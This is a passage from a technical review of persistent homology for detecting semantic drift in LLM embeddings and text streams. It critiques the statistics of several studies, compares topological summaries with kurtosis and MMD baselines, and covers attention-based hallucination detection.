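PCA also requires a choice of how many dimensions to keep. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that a normalised version of PCA limits the damage from noise, but Damrich and colleagues object that it assumes the true dimension is known, which is unrealistic. Instead, they link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure distance by how easily a random walk along the links gets from one point to another. A few stray links across the circle hardly affect this distance, and the method recovered the loop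 in 50 dimensions. Their evidence comes from artificial shapes and gene-activity data, so it isn't clear how well the method works on text.

Whether a topological feature is judged real can depend on the null model. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) examined loops among the gene embeddings of the model scGPT. The loops exceeded one null in 11 of 12 layers, but none of 24 tests was significant against a stricter null that rewired the links between neighbours. The genes are therefore not arranged at random, but the loops seem to add little to the information in the list of neighbours.

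A claim of drift needs a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that the old and new texts come from the same distribution. Researchers can simulate this hypothesis by shuffling the old and new labels among the texts and recomputing the difference between the barcodes each time. Showing that the clouds differ from a Gaussian isn't enough, since both might contain the same real loops.

### Overlapping subsamples are not independent

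*Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) describes how to compare two groups of barcodes. The method assumes that each barcode comes from a new, independently drawn set of points. Barcodes from subsamples of one set of texts don't meet this condition.

Treating Malhotra and colleagues' 64 overlapping subsamples as independent would understate the uncertainty, and the size of the error is easiest to calculate for an average. Suppose one coordinate of the embeddings has variance 1. The average of 250 prompts then has a variance of 1/250 = 0.004, and drawing more subsamples from the same prompts can't reduce it. The averages of 160-prompt subsamples vary around the average of the 250 with a variance of 1/160 − 1/250 = 0.00225. Dividing this by 64, as if the subsamples were independent, gives 0.000035, which is about 115 times too small. The standard error would be about 11 times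 too small.

If two sets of 250 prompts came from the same distribution, a test at the 5% level would then give a false positive about 85% of the time. Taking more subsamples raises this rate, because the calculated error keeps shrinking while the real error doesn't. The figures would differ for barcode summaries, but the cause is the same.

When Malhotra and colleagues ran such tests for comparison, the p-values fell far below 0.05. For their main analysis, they averaged the 64 summaries into one for each combination of model, training objective, type of prompt, layer and checkpoint. To test whether different training data lead to different shapes, they shuffled the data labels between whole training runs. One run for each of the three kinds of data isn't enough, because swapping the labels leaves the total difference between the runs unchanged. They therefore trained three of the models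 three times on each kind, which gave nine runs per model.

They count 1,680 ways to assign nine runs to three labelled groups and give 1/1,681 as the smallest possible p-value. But their statistic doesn't depend on which group has which label, so each division is counted six times and only 280 are distinct. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 1/280. This doesn't affect their conclusions, because the p-values from this test were all above 0.9.

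### Wording in the embeddings

Even a change of shape that passes these tests may not be a change of meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured how strongly shared words pull texts together at each layer. They used sets of three sentences, such as

- the anchor, "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake";
- a paraphrase, "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon";
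- a distractor, "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, a layer would pass a third of the time.

The models were versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, plus two models trained to produce embeddings. Shared wording caused errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. The embedding models were almost perfect on statements of fact, where the distractor named a different person or place. They did much worse on image captions when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation, such as putting a parked motorcycle outside a building instead of inside it.

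Errors from shared wording were most common in the layers where wording was hardest to recover, so choosing one of those layers is unlikely to avoid the problem. These layers were at around half the depth, where a simple classifier had the most trouble identifying the original tokens from the hidden states. Their embeddings also did worse on several tests of meaning.

If a company gives half its customers a form that begins every message with "I am writing to report", the embeddings of those messages might form a separate group. This would add a long H0 bar to the barcode even though the complaints are the same as before. Researchers can check for this effect by paraphrasing the old texts and computing how much the barcode changes. A claimed drift in meaning should produce a clearly larger change than the paraphrasing does.

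Malhotra and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using fixed prompts, but training could still have moved the hidden states by changing how strongly the model encodes wording.

### Length, token, layer and embedding model

Text length can produce a convincing false result. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examines Liu's earlier finding that conservative comments on Reddit, but not liberal ones, had become more alike after late 2022, as measured by the average cosine similarity between comments. Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With the original embedding model, DeBERTa, the average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, a rise eight times the size of the reported effect.

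The same change would affect a barcode. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the typical distance between comments falls from 0.44 to 0.25. If all distances shrank by the same proportion, every bar would be 42% shorter. The bars would be 16% shorter for BGE, a model trained to compare sentences, and at most about 1.5% shorter for mpnet, another such model. Uniform shrinkage wouldn't change a scale-free summary such as persistence entropy, but this shrinkage isn't uniform. Liu and Shu found that very short and very long comments each occupy their own region of DeBERTa's space, so a mixture of lengths could form groups unrelated to subject matter.

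*Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) used a placebo as its control. It replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and any month, which kept the lengths but removed everything else about the original. The placebo reproduced 81% of the reported difference between the two camps. The paper adds that the first version of the analysis had contained a warning sign. That version tried 2,377 alternative dates for the break, and the release of ChatGPT fell at the median, but it still reported the effect.

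Liu and Shu correct for length by comparing only comments of similar length and averaging the results. They warn that another common correction, subtracting the overall average embedding and rescaling the vectors to length 1, can reverse a real effect. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes a similar problem with conversation length, where the number of turns dominated the geometric features.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that long texts have similar embeddings because they cover more varied content, not because of length itself. An embedding model combines the parts of a text into one vector, and when those parts differ in meaning, the result is a compromise that represents none of them well. For example, the average of two sentence vectors at right angles has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. Shortening comments can't settle which explanation is right,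 because it removes content along with words. If Gao and colleagues are right, matching texts for length may not be enough when one set changes subject more often within each text.

The choice of tokens also affects the results. When Malhotra and colleagues averaged the last 16 tokens of each prompt instead of using only the final one, the number of significant differences between training objectives fell from 12 of 30 to 0 for Phi-3 and from 10 of 30 to 1 for Mistral. The tests they used overstate significance, but this flaw affects both versions. The differences seem to lie in the final token, which isn't necessarily the best summary of a text's meaning. In Rizwan and colleagues' experiments, averages over all tokens generally separated paraphrases from distractors better than final tokens did.

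Bar lengths from different embedding models aren't comparable. Gao and colleagues embedded the same sentences with three popular models and found average distances of about 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, although the models perform similarly in practice. If a provider replaces its embedding model halfway through a study, the barcode may change even though the texts haven't. The old texts then need to be embedded again with the new model before any comparison.

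### Baselines, thresholds and a list of controls

Some real changes in a barcode can be detected without topology. If training makes every hidden state 10% longer, every bar grows by 10%, and so does the average distance between points. Malhotra and colleagues therefore also measured the movement of the average, the total variance and the mean distance on the same clouds. Adding neighbour distances and MMD would make this a stricter test of topology. Kaleche found that kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, detected one artificial change at least as well as his best barcode summary.

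The Wasserstein distance adds up many small shifts, so a value above zero means little until researchers know how large the distance is when nothing of interest has changed.

A detector with a good AUC can also be useless as an alarm. In one of Kaleche's experiments, a detector based on the first landscape function had an AUC of 0.75, but it caught none of the altered windows when the threshold was set so that 1% of normal windows triggered it. Total persistence, computed from the same barcodes, caught 75%. Because results can depend this much on the summary, researchers should choose it in advance. Testing 41 features at five layers gives 205 tests, of which about ten would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

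A claim of semantic drift based on topology needs at least these controls:

- a null model that removes the claimed effect and keeps as much else as possible, such as the covariance or the text lengths;
- cheap geometric baselines, computed on the same points and given the same chance to detect the change;
- independent replications, with new texts or new training runs instead of more subsamples of the old ones;
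- texts matched for wording and length, or a measurement of how much paraphrasing and shortening alone change the barcode;
- a false-positive rate fixed in advance and checked on data without drift, because the nominal rate can be wrong: in simulations by Liu and Shu with no change in length, a test at the 5% level gave false alarms in 10 to 15% of runs.

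## Detecting drift in a stream of text embeddings

These controls work well on a stream of incoming texts, because there is usually plenty of undrifted text for calibration. Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants to know whether its customers have begun to write about different things. It can turn each message into a point with a fixed embedding model and compare recent points with older ones. The messages can drift even if the chatbot has not changed.

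### How a monitor raises an alarm

The monitor cuts the stream into windows of, say, 200 messages. For each window it computes a statistic, such as the Wasserstein distance between the window's barcode and the barcode of a reference window from a period without drift. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The company sets the threshold by running the monitor on many normal windows and seeing how high the statistic goes by chance.

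The reference window can stay fixed or move with the stream. *PERCEPT* (2022), which detects changes from persistence diagrams, uses the Wasserstein distance between diagrams at adjacent times as one of its baselines. A detector that compares adjacent windows adapts to gradual, harmless change, but it can miss slow drift. If each window differs from the one before by 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the alarm never goes off. With a fixed reference, it would go off at the sixth window if the differences add up. The *PERCEPT* simulations used data with built-in topological structure, so they don't show whether real text has any.

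The threshold matters because most windows are normal. A monitor that checks 1,000 normal windows a day raises 50 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 10 at a rate of 1%. A useful monitor needs high recall (the share of drifted windows that trigger the alarm) at a rate that low. The AUC doesn't measure this, because it also includes performance at thresholds that would produce hundreds of false alarms a day.

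### Drift that leaves the average in place

Yang's *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* compares eight topological features with six classical baselines on streams of text embeddings. The paper appears on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, but it was probably a workshop paper, because its URL has a different format from those of the main-conference papers in *icml 2026*, a dataset of the conference programme.

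Yang designed three kinds of drift that are hard to detect from the average embedding. Subtopic reweighting changes how common each subtopic is while keeping the average approximately fixed. Style perturbation changes how the texts are written. Geometric reorganisation rearranges the embeddings while keeping their average exactly fixed. The experiments used two datasets, two embedding models and five random seeds.

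Topological methods did best on geometric reorganisation, where the Wasserstein distance between H0 barcodes reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for the best classical baseline, MMD with a Gaussian kernel. Classical methods did better on subtopic reweighting, and no method had more than moderate power to detect changes in style.

An AUC of 0.858 is still too low for a usable alarm. If the scores of normal and drifted windows followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch about 21% of drifted windows at a false-positive rate of 1%, and MMD, with an AUC of 0.782, would catch about 11%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the actual recall could differ.

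Yang reports p < 0.001 for the gap between the two methods, using a paired permutation test. The test randomly swaps the methods' labels within each pair of results and checks how often a gap at least this large appears. Five seeds alone can't give such a small value, because five pairs allow only 32 combinations of swaps and the smallest possible p-value is 1/32. The test must therefore have combined results across datasets, embedding models or windows. Those results probably share many of the same texts, and if so, the p-value overstates the evidence.

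The successful feature also has little to do with holes. H0 bars end at the link lengths of the minimum spanning tree, so the Wasserstein distance between the H0 barcodes of two windows of equal size mostly compares two sorted lists of those lengths. A statistic built from nearest-neighbour distances might detect the same change.

Geometry may explain the failure on subtopic reweighting. Suppose a stream has three subtopics at −1, 0 and +1 on a line, each with a third of the messages, and the shares then change to 45%, 10% and 45%. The average remains at 0. The two long H0 bars, which reflect the gaps between subtopics, also stay almost the same because the groups are as far apart as before. But the variance rises from 0.67 to 0.90, and MMD responds directly to the change in the share of points at each location.

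This is a serious limitation for a monitor of meaning, because what people write about often changes in this way. Weak performance on style matters less. If the company only cares about the subject of its customers' messages, an alarm triggered by a change of style is a false alarm.

### A change that preserves the average and the covariance

Kaleche made the comparison harder for classical methods by designing a change that leaves the average and covariance exactly the same. He worked mainly with windows of 200 newsgroup posts, reduced to about nine dimensions. He decided in advance that persistent homology would win only if it beat the best baseline at a low false-positive rate without raising more false alarms on legitimate changes of topic.

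His first two changes were simpler. One added points away from the region where the embeddings normally lie, and the other made the texts in a window more alike. The distance between covariance matrices detected both with an AUC of 1.00, while his first topological statistic did no better than chance. That statistic was the area between a window's first persistence landscape and the average landscape of the reference windows.

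He next made the texts more alike, then stretched and shifted their embeddings to match the original average and covariance. By design, covariance can't detect this change, and its AUC was 0.54 to 0.66. The stretched points are no longer the embeddings of actual posts, so the experiment tests sensitivity to shape, and the change in shape may not correspond to any change in meaning.

One of his baselines was kurtosis, which extends the variance to fourth powers:

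b = E[((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))²],

where μ is the average, Σ is the covariance matrix and E is the average over the points. The expression inside the outer brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the squared distance from the average after rescaling the cloud to have equal spread in every direction. In the earlier one-dimensional example, half the points were at −1 and half at +1, so b is 1. The cloud with an eighth of its points at −2, three quarters at 0 and an eighth at +2 has the same average and variance, but its b is (1/4) × 16 = 4.

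Another baseline, the radial test, compares the whole distribution of Mahalanobis distances in a window with the distribution in the reference. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

| Detector | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 1% false positives | Time per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| First landscape | 0.06 | 0.00 | 4.64 ms |
| Bottleneck distance to the reference | 0.55 | 0.28 | not reported |
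| Persistence entropy | 0.71 | 0.42 | not reported |
| Total persistence | 0.94 | 0.75 | 4.64 ms |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.46 ms |
| Kurtosis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 ms |
| Radial test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 ms |
| MMD with a well-chosen bandwidth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 ms |

Total persistence is a reasonable detector here and beat the nearest-neighbour baseline, but kurtosis detected every changed window with a fraction of the computation. The difference in AUC is small, with 0.97 for total persistence (95% interval 0.91 to 1.00) and 1.00 for kurtosis. On a second collection, of news articles, total persistence also reached 1.00.

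Kaleche set the thresholds on 2,000 normal windows and measured recall on 200 changed ones. The newsgroup collection has only about 20,000 posts, so 2,000 windows of 200 must use each post about 20 times on average. The false-positive rates should be accurate for this collection but could be higher for new posts on other subjects. He also had the changed windows available when he selected the MMD bandwidth and the best of four barcode summaries, and a real monitor wouldn't have them. Kurtosis has no such setting, so this objection applies least to its result.

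The change may also suit kurtosis particularly well. Kaleche proves that kurtosis rises steadily as a hollow shell fills in to become a solid ball, with the average squared distance from the centre held fixed. His artificial changes seem to move clouds along similar paths. He therefore presents the result as a finding about these changes and gives an example of a hole that kurtosis can't detect.

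Data that he tailored to defeat the cheap statistics defeated persistence as well.

### The effect of the summary and the bandwidth

The landscape and total persistence use the same barcode but can give very different results. Suppose a window's H1 barcode has one bar from 1 to 1.5 and a hundred short bars from 1.20 to 1.25. If a change halves the length of every short bar, total persistence falls from 5.5 to 3.0, but the first landscape stays the same because the tents of the short bars all lie beneath that of the long one.

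Kaleche first concluded that persistent homology gets worse as embeddings gain dimensions, because the landscape's AUC fell from 0.89 with 384-dimensional embeddings to 0.64 with 1,024-dimensional ones. He withdrew the conclusion when total persistence scored 1.00 on both. The landscape's poor results also vary a good deal by chance, with AUCs of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.75 across three runs with the same settings.

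He also tried the distance to a measure, the remedy for outliers described earlier, which changes how the complex grows. It lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.83 for total persistence and from 0.75 to 0.53 for the landscape. Outliers were evidently not the main problem, and averaging over neighbours may have blurred the difference visible in the ordinary barcode.

MMD is just as sensitive to its bandwidth. The usual default is the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth σ to the median distance between points. With this default, MMD had an AUC of 0.60 on the change that preserved the covariance. With σ at a quarter of the default or less, its AUC was 1.00.

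In Kaleche's reduced clouds, for example, a point's nearest neighbour is typically at 0.29 times the median distance. With the default bandwidth, the kernel gives a point and its nearest neighbour a similarity of 0.96, and two points at the median distance a similarity of 0.61, so points across the whole cloud contribute to the result. With a quarter of that bandwidth, the similarities are 0.51 and 0.0003, so the result depends almost entirely on nearby points.

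A wide kernel also makes MMD mostly compare averages and covariances. If we expand the Gaussian kernel in powers of 1/σ², the leading term of MMD² is the squared distance between the averages divided by σ². The difference between the covariances first appears in the 1/σ⁴ term, and finer differences appear only at higher powers. MMD with a wide kernel is therefore weak at detecting changes that leave the average and covariance unchanged.

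*Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023), which applied MMD to document embeddings, had already called the choice of kernel crucial. Researchers can avoid choosing a bandwidth by using the radial test or ASK-NN, the neighbour-counting test of Zakharov and colleagues. But they still have to choose the number of neighbours for ASK-NN, and Kaleche's comparison doesn't include it.

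### The scale law

Kaleche explains the importance of bandwidth with a theorem about moments, which are averages of products of the coordinates. The average is a moment of order 1, the covariance uses moments of order 2, and kurtosis uses order 4. Suppose the cloud lies between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, and a feature with radius ε contains a share f of the points. To certify that the feature exists, a test built from moments up to order N needs

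N ≥ log(1/f) / (2ε),

where log is the natural logarithm.

Such a test averages a polynomial of degree N over all the points. To reveal the feature, the polynomial must be large near it and small everywhere else. But a polynomial of limited degree can't rise too sharply. If it stays between −1 and 1 outside the feature, it can reach at most about e^(2Nε) inside. The feature then adds about f·e^(2Nε) to the average, while the rest of the cloud can add or subtract up to 1. The test can't detect the feature until f·e^(2Nε) is about 1, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

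For a feature that has a radius of 0.3 and contains a tenth of the points, N must be at least 3.8, so order 4 might be enough. If the radius shrinks to 0.05, N must be at least 23. In nine dimensions there are 714 moments of order 4 or lower but about 28 million of order 23 or lower, far too many to estimate from 200 texts. The feature's radius ε matters more than its share of the points f, since halving ε doubles the required order, while halving f from a tenth to a twentieth raises it by only 30%.

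The law rules out orders that are too low, but it never shows that a particular order is high enough. Kaleche demonstrates this by comparing an annulus (a flat ring) with a uniformly filled disk of radius 0.96. The annulus's points are spread evenly in direction, and their distances from the centre are spread evenly between 0.295 and 1.

| | Annulus | Disk |
|---|---|---|
| Average position | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
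| Average squared distance from the centre | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| Average fourth power of the distance | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Average sixth power of the distance | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| Share of points within 0.295 of the centre | 0 | 9.5% |

Both shapes are rotationally symmetric, so these averages determine all their moments up to order 4, and those moments agree. Kurtosis therefore can't distinguish the shapes, even though the law for a hole of this size requires only N ≥ 3.8. Kaleche could distinguish them by their barcodes. With 1,200 points in each cloud, the longest H1 bar was 0.455 for the annulus and 0.118 for the disk.

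The hole does affect some simple statistics, though. Moments of order 6 differ slightly, and a count of the points near the centre would give about 114 for the disk and none for the annulus. The radial test would probably also detect the difference with 1,200 points in each sample, since its statistic is about 0.095 and significance at the 5% level requires about 0.056. With 200 points in each, the threshold rises to 0.136, so the radial test would often miss the difference. A useful next check would be whether the barcode still shows the hole at that size.

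The law also applies only to certifying the feature, whatever the rest of the cloud looks like. Detecting a change can be much easier. If 5% of the messages move into a tight clump on one side of the cloud, the average moves too, and a test of order 1 may detect the change even though it gives no information about the clump.

MMD isn't a polynomial test, so the law doesn't limit it. A Gaussian of width ε is large near the feature and close to zero far away, which a low-degree polynomial can't be. Kaleche infers that the best bandwidth should be about ε. To check this, he replaced a small share of each window with a clump of known radius and tried 24 bandwidths. Across 26 runs with two embedding models and two text collections, the median ratio of the best bandwidth to ε was 1.12, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 1.01 and 1.52.

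Individual runs varied from 0.65 to 4.07. In the setting with the widest variation, detection peaked at two bandwidths, one near ε and the other near the median distance between points, with almost equal AUCs. The default bandwidth therefore works well for some changes. Perhaps the clump shifted the average in those runs, and a wide kernel detects such a shift easily.

A company monitoring its messages doesn't know how large the next change will be. Kaleche estimates ε by finding the distance at which changed windows have the largest excess of neighbours over normal windows, but this estimate is 1.6 to 3.0 times too large. He therefore halved it, and MMD then had an AUC of 0.95 in both settings he tried. In one of them, however, the highest AUC in the original search over bandwidths was only 0.83, which suggests these figures are quite noisy. A simpler option is to run MMD at several bandwidths,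 take the strongest result, and set its threshold using normal windows.

### Detection delay and cost

A monitor should also raise the alarm soon after the drift begins. Kaleche set each detector to give one false alarm per 100 windows on average, then counted the windows that passed before it detected the change. Kurtosis, MMD at a quarter of the default bandwidth, the radial test and total persistence raised an alarm on the first changed window in all 25 streams.

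The first landscape raised an alarm in 10 of the 25 streams within 20 windows. At one false alarm per 100 windows, about 18% of streams without drift would trigger an alarm in that time, so this is only modestly better than chance. The version based on the distance to a measure raised no alarms.

He set these thresholds on only 120 normal windows, so each depends on one or two extreme values. Real drift may also take longer to show. If a window of 200 messages moves forward by 50 messages at a time, only a quarter of it is new at the first check after a sudden change. A gradual change, such as customers taking up a new product, would take even longer to detect.

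Computing a barcode took 116 times as long as computing kurtosis and about 4.6 times as long as computing MMD, but the absolute time is small. A million messages a day, cut into 5,000 separate windows, would take about 23 seconds of computing a day for barcodes and 0.2 seconds for kurtosis. Yang reports 37 to 45 milliseconds per window for topological methods, which would be just under four minutes a day at most. Embedding the messages would very likely take much longer than that.

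Computing time is a stronger reason to avoid topology when windows are larger or when researchers recompute the statistic for many shuffles of the data. At Kaleche's speed, 1,000 shuffles for a single window would take nearly five seconds with barcodes and 0.04 seconds with kurtosis. MMD also becomes slow with larger windows because it compares all pairs of points. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) cites earlier work that found MMD suitable for many dimensions but impractical for large volumes of data. Short windows avoid this problem for both topology and MMD.

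### Whether the two studies conflict

Yang found a topological feature that beat MMD, while Kaleche found that MMD beat every topological summary he tried. The kernel bandwidth could explain the difference. Yang's abstract specifies a Gaussian kernel (MMD-RBF) but not its bandwidth. If Yang used the median heuristic, the AUC of 0.782 may understate what MMD can do. Reducing the bandwidth raised Kaleche's AUC for MMD by 0.40, and a gain of 0.08 would eliminate topology's lead in Yang's study.

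Even with the same bandwidth, both results could be right. Yang's geometric reorganisation leaves the average unchanged, while Kaleche's change leaves both the average and the covariance unchanged. Kaleche's four summaries also did not include the Wasserstein distance between H0 barcodes, which was the feature that did best for Yang. That distance may detect drift better than the first landscape or the bottleneck distance because it adds up many small differences between bars.

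Rerunning Yang's three kinds of drift with MMD at several bandwidths, kurtosis and nearest-neighbour distances could settle the matter. If the H0 distance still had the highest AUC on geometric reorganisation, that would be good evidence that the barcode adds information. Until then, I would give more weight to the tuned comparison, because a baseline with an unsuitable bandwidth is easy to beat.

 

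### Where topology might still win

Kaleche argues that topology has a better chance of detecting changes in fine structure, or in structure at several scales, than the coarse changes he tested, which involved one main scale. For example, he constructs nested shells whose moments match those of a solid ball. One shell matches the ball up to order 2, two shells up to order 6, and three up to order 10. No fixed order of moments is enough to distinguish every number of shells from the ball, but a single barcode can record all the shells.

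The difficulty comes more from the size of the features than from their number. In two dimensions, when Kaleche kept the size fixed and increased the number of features from 1 to 16, the order needed to detect them rose only from 4 to 8. Nested shells require high orders because fitting more of them into the same space narrows the gaps between them.

In a stream of customer messages, fine structure might mean that billing complaints have split from one broad group into a dozen small ones with narrow gaps between them. MMD with a single bandwidth would require the company to know the width of the gaps in advance, but a barcode wouldn't, because it covers every scale. Using MMD with several bandwidths would reduce this advantage.

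Fine structure is also hard to detect with barcodes, because a feature that contains 5% of a 200-message window is outlined by only ten points. Any short bars it produces would have to stand out among the many that arise by chance. They could easily be lost in the sum used for total persistence, so the best summary for coarse changes may be a poor choice for fine ones. Kaleche's experiments with small clumps measured only MMD, which still worked best at a bandwidth near ε when the clump's radius was 0.28 times the typical distance between neighbours. Computing barcodes for the same clumps, and for nested groups of real texts, would test his suggestion directly.

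## Drift in generated text and conversations

A monitor can also check a model's answers, but these are harder to compare than incoming messages because they depend on the wording of the prompt, chance and earlier turns of the conversation. Some researchers have applied persistent homology to sets of answers, chains of rewrites and the links between an answer and its prompt. Researchers studying long conversations and communities of AI agents have mostly used distances and angles, which are geometric rather than topological measures.

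### Answers to reworded prompts

If someone asks a model for the same thing in several ways, the answers should mean much the same. In the 2026 workshop paper *Geometric and Topological Structure of LLM Responses under Prompt Variations*, Symonov, Palagin and Symonov treat each answer as a point and compute a barcode for each set of answers. They compare repeated answers to an unchanged prompt with answers to paraphrases of it and answers to versions with reordered or restructured instructions. They conclude that paraphrasing mainly spreads the answers out, while restructuring breaks the cloud of points into fragments.

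The number of fragments is the number of H0 bars longer than a threshold. The table gives the average count, with the mean cosine distance between answers in brackets.

| Kind of prompt | Unchanged | Paraphrased | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 1.0 (0.01) | 7.5 (0.03) | 7.0 (0.05) |
| Logical | 1.0 (0.01) | 7.5 (0.13) | 8.0 (0.11) |
| Instructions | 5.0 (0.02) | 6.5 (0.12) | 9.0 (0.17) |

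For factual and logical prompts, paraphrasing fragments the cloud about as much as restructuring does. Only the instruction prompts fit the conclusion, and their averages, like the others, each seem to come from just two prompts. The standard deviations of the nine counts are all 0, 0.707, 1.414 or 2.121, which are the values for two whole numbers that differ by 0, 1, 2 or 3.

The count also depends on how far apart the answers are. If ten answers lie evenly along a line, 0.02 apart, and the threshold is 0.05, no finite bar is long enough to count. If the spacing grows to 0.06, all nine finite bars count, although the answers still form no groups. For the instruction prompts, the mean distance rose along with the count, so greater spread might explain both. Separate groups of answers would produce clear blocks in a distance table, but Symonov and colleagues note that their tables for paraphrased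 prompts show none. Dividing every bar's length by the mean distance before counting would help distinguish fragmentation from spread.

One stability index combines several barcode summaries, including the share of total H0 bar length that lies outside the longest bar. A higher share is supposed to mean more fragmentation, but the opposite may be true. If only the finite bars are counted, ten evenly spaced answers have nine equal bars and a share of 8/9. If the same answers form two tight groups, with gaps of 0.01 inside the groups and 0.5 between them, the share is only 0.08/0.58 = 0.14. Including the infinite bar would correct this, but would require choosing a cutoff for its length.

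The mean cosine distance, the simpler measure in this study, rose whenever the prompts varied, so the barcodes have not yet provided any information that the distances don't.

### Chains of rewriting

Sungyeon Hong and Ben Swift of the Australian National University (ANU) built PANIC, a system that resembles the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it to one another. One AI model generates an image from a text, another writes a caption for the image, and the caption becomes the next text. Hong and Swift presented the work at an IEEE conference in 2025, and the ANU School of Cybernetics describes it in *Playing Telephone with AI*.

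Each point is an image or a caption, and each run of the system produces a cloud of points. Hong and Swift compare runs that use different models. Some runs cluster tightly around a few themes, which seem to depend on the models. In some cases the distribution of persistence entropy has two peaks, which they interpret as the system moving between an ordered state and a more exploratory one. The account contains no figures and no mention of a simpler measure.

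Repetition alone could produce the two peaks. If a run of 100 outputs contains only four distinct ones, only three finite H0 bars have positive length, so the H0 entropy is at most ln 3 = 1.10. A run with no repeats can reach ln 99 = 4.60. Counting distinct outputs would reveal the same difference. A barcode also ignores the order of the points, so it can't show that a run moved from one state to the other and back. The two peaks could also appear if some runs were repetitive throughout and others varied throughout.

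Dasgupta (2026), in *Scale-Dependent Semantic Dynamics Revealed by Allan Deviation*, uses the order of the sentences within a text. His method is statistical, with no topology. He measures the cosine distance from each sentence to the next, averages these steps over blocks of τ sentences, and calculates how much neighbouring blocks differ:

σ(τ) = √(½ · average of (ȳₖ₊₁ − ȳₖ)²),

where ȳₖ is the average step in block k. If the steps vary independently, longer blocks smooth out the variation and σ falls in proportion to 1/√τ. When the rate of decline departs by more than 15% from its value for short blocks, Dasgupta says that the text has reached its context horizon.

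In samples of 802 texts per source, human texts reached this horizon at 37 sentences and texts from five older models reached it at 13 to 26. Dasgupta suggests that the models' texts stop introducing new ideas sooner, but the difference could also come from text length, because short texts contain few long blocks and their σ becomes unreliable sooner. He reports that dividing the horizon by the length of the text obscures the difference, as we would expect if the models had simply written shorter texts. Cutting all the texts to the same number of sentences would test whether length explains the difference.

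Step sizes also don't measure how far a text has strayed from its opening. A text that alternates between two subjects can have the same step sizes as one that moves steadily away from where it began.

### From the prompt to the answer

Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the prompt before they answer. We can think of hallucination in such an answer as drift from the prompt. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) look for this drift in the model's attention. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones. These weights add up to one and determine how much each of those tokens contributes to the current token's new hidden state.

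Here the points are the tokens of one prompt and its answer, and the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them. The researchers set all distances within the prompt to zero and add up the lengths of the finite H0 bars. They prove that this sum is the smallest total length of links needed to attach every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. They then divide the sum by the number of answer tokens.

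Suppose an answer has two tokens. If the first gives a weight of 0.9 to one prompt word and the second gives 0.8 to another prompt word, the links have lengths 0.1 and 0.2, and the score is 0.15. In a less grounded answer, the first token might give at most 0.2 to any prompt word, and the second might give 0.7 to the first answer token. The links then have lengths 0.8 and 0.3, and the score is 0.55.

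Only some heads are useful for this, so the full method, TOHA, uses about 100 labelled answers to choose up to ten heads and averages their scores. Bazarova and colleagues tested it on 21 combinations of five open-weight models and five datasets. AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.96, with the lowest values on summaries of news articles and the highest on question answering.

One alternative that takes little compute scores an answer by the model's greatest uncertainty about the next token anywhere in it. TOHA had a higher AUC in 15 of the 21 combinations, the same in three and a lower one in three, but the uncertainty score needs no labelled answers. SelfCheckGPT, which generates extra answers and checks whether they agree, performed closer to TOHA. When SelfCheckGPT generated 20 extra answers, TOHA did better in 13 comparisons, equally well in one and worse in seven. TOHA is far faster, though,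 because it needs no extra answers.

TOHA's divergence also did well against simpler attention features, such as the entropy of the attention weights and the Wasserstein distance between the prompt's barcode and the answer's. In tests on two models, classifiers trained on the divergence from every head reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86 on one question-answering dataset and 0.96 to 0.98 on another. The best alternative, used the same way, reached 0.73 to 0.77 on the first dataset and 0.70 to 0.77 on the second.

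The advantage seems to come more from measuring how well the answer attaches to the prompt than from measuring the overall shape of the graph. When the researchers kept the distances within the prompt and used the minimum spanning tree of the whole graph, the AUC on one dataset fell to 0.37 and 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

An even simpler score might therefore be enough. For each answer token, we could take 1 minus its largest attention weight on any earlier token, then average the results. Linking each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most also connects them all to the prompt, so this score is never lower than the divergence. The two are equal in the two-token examples. The researchers' comparison of attention features does not include this score, so it would make a good baseline.

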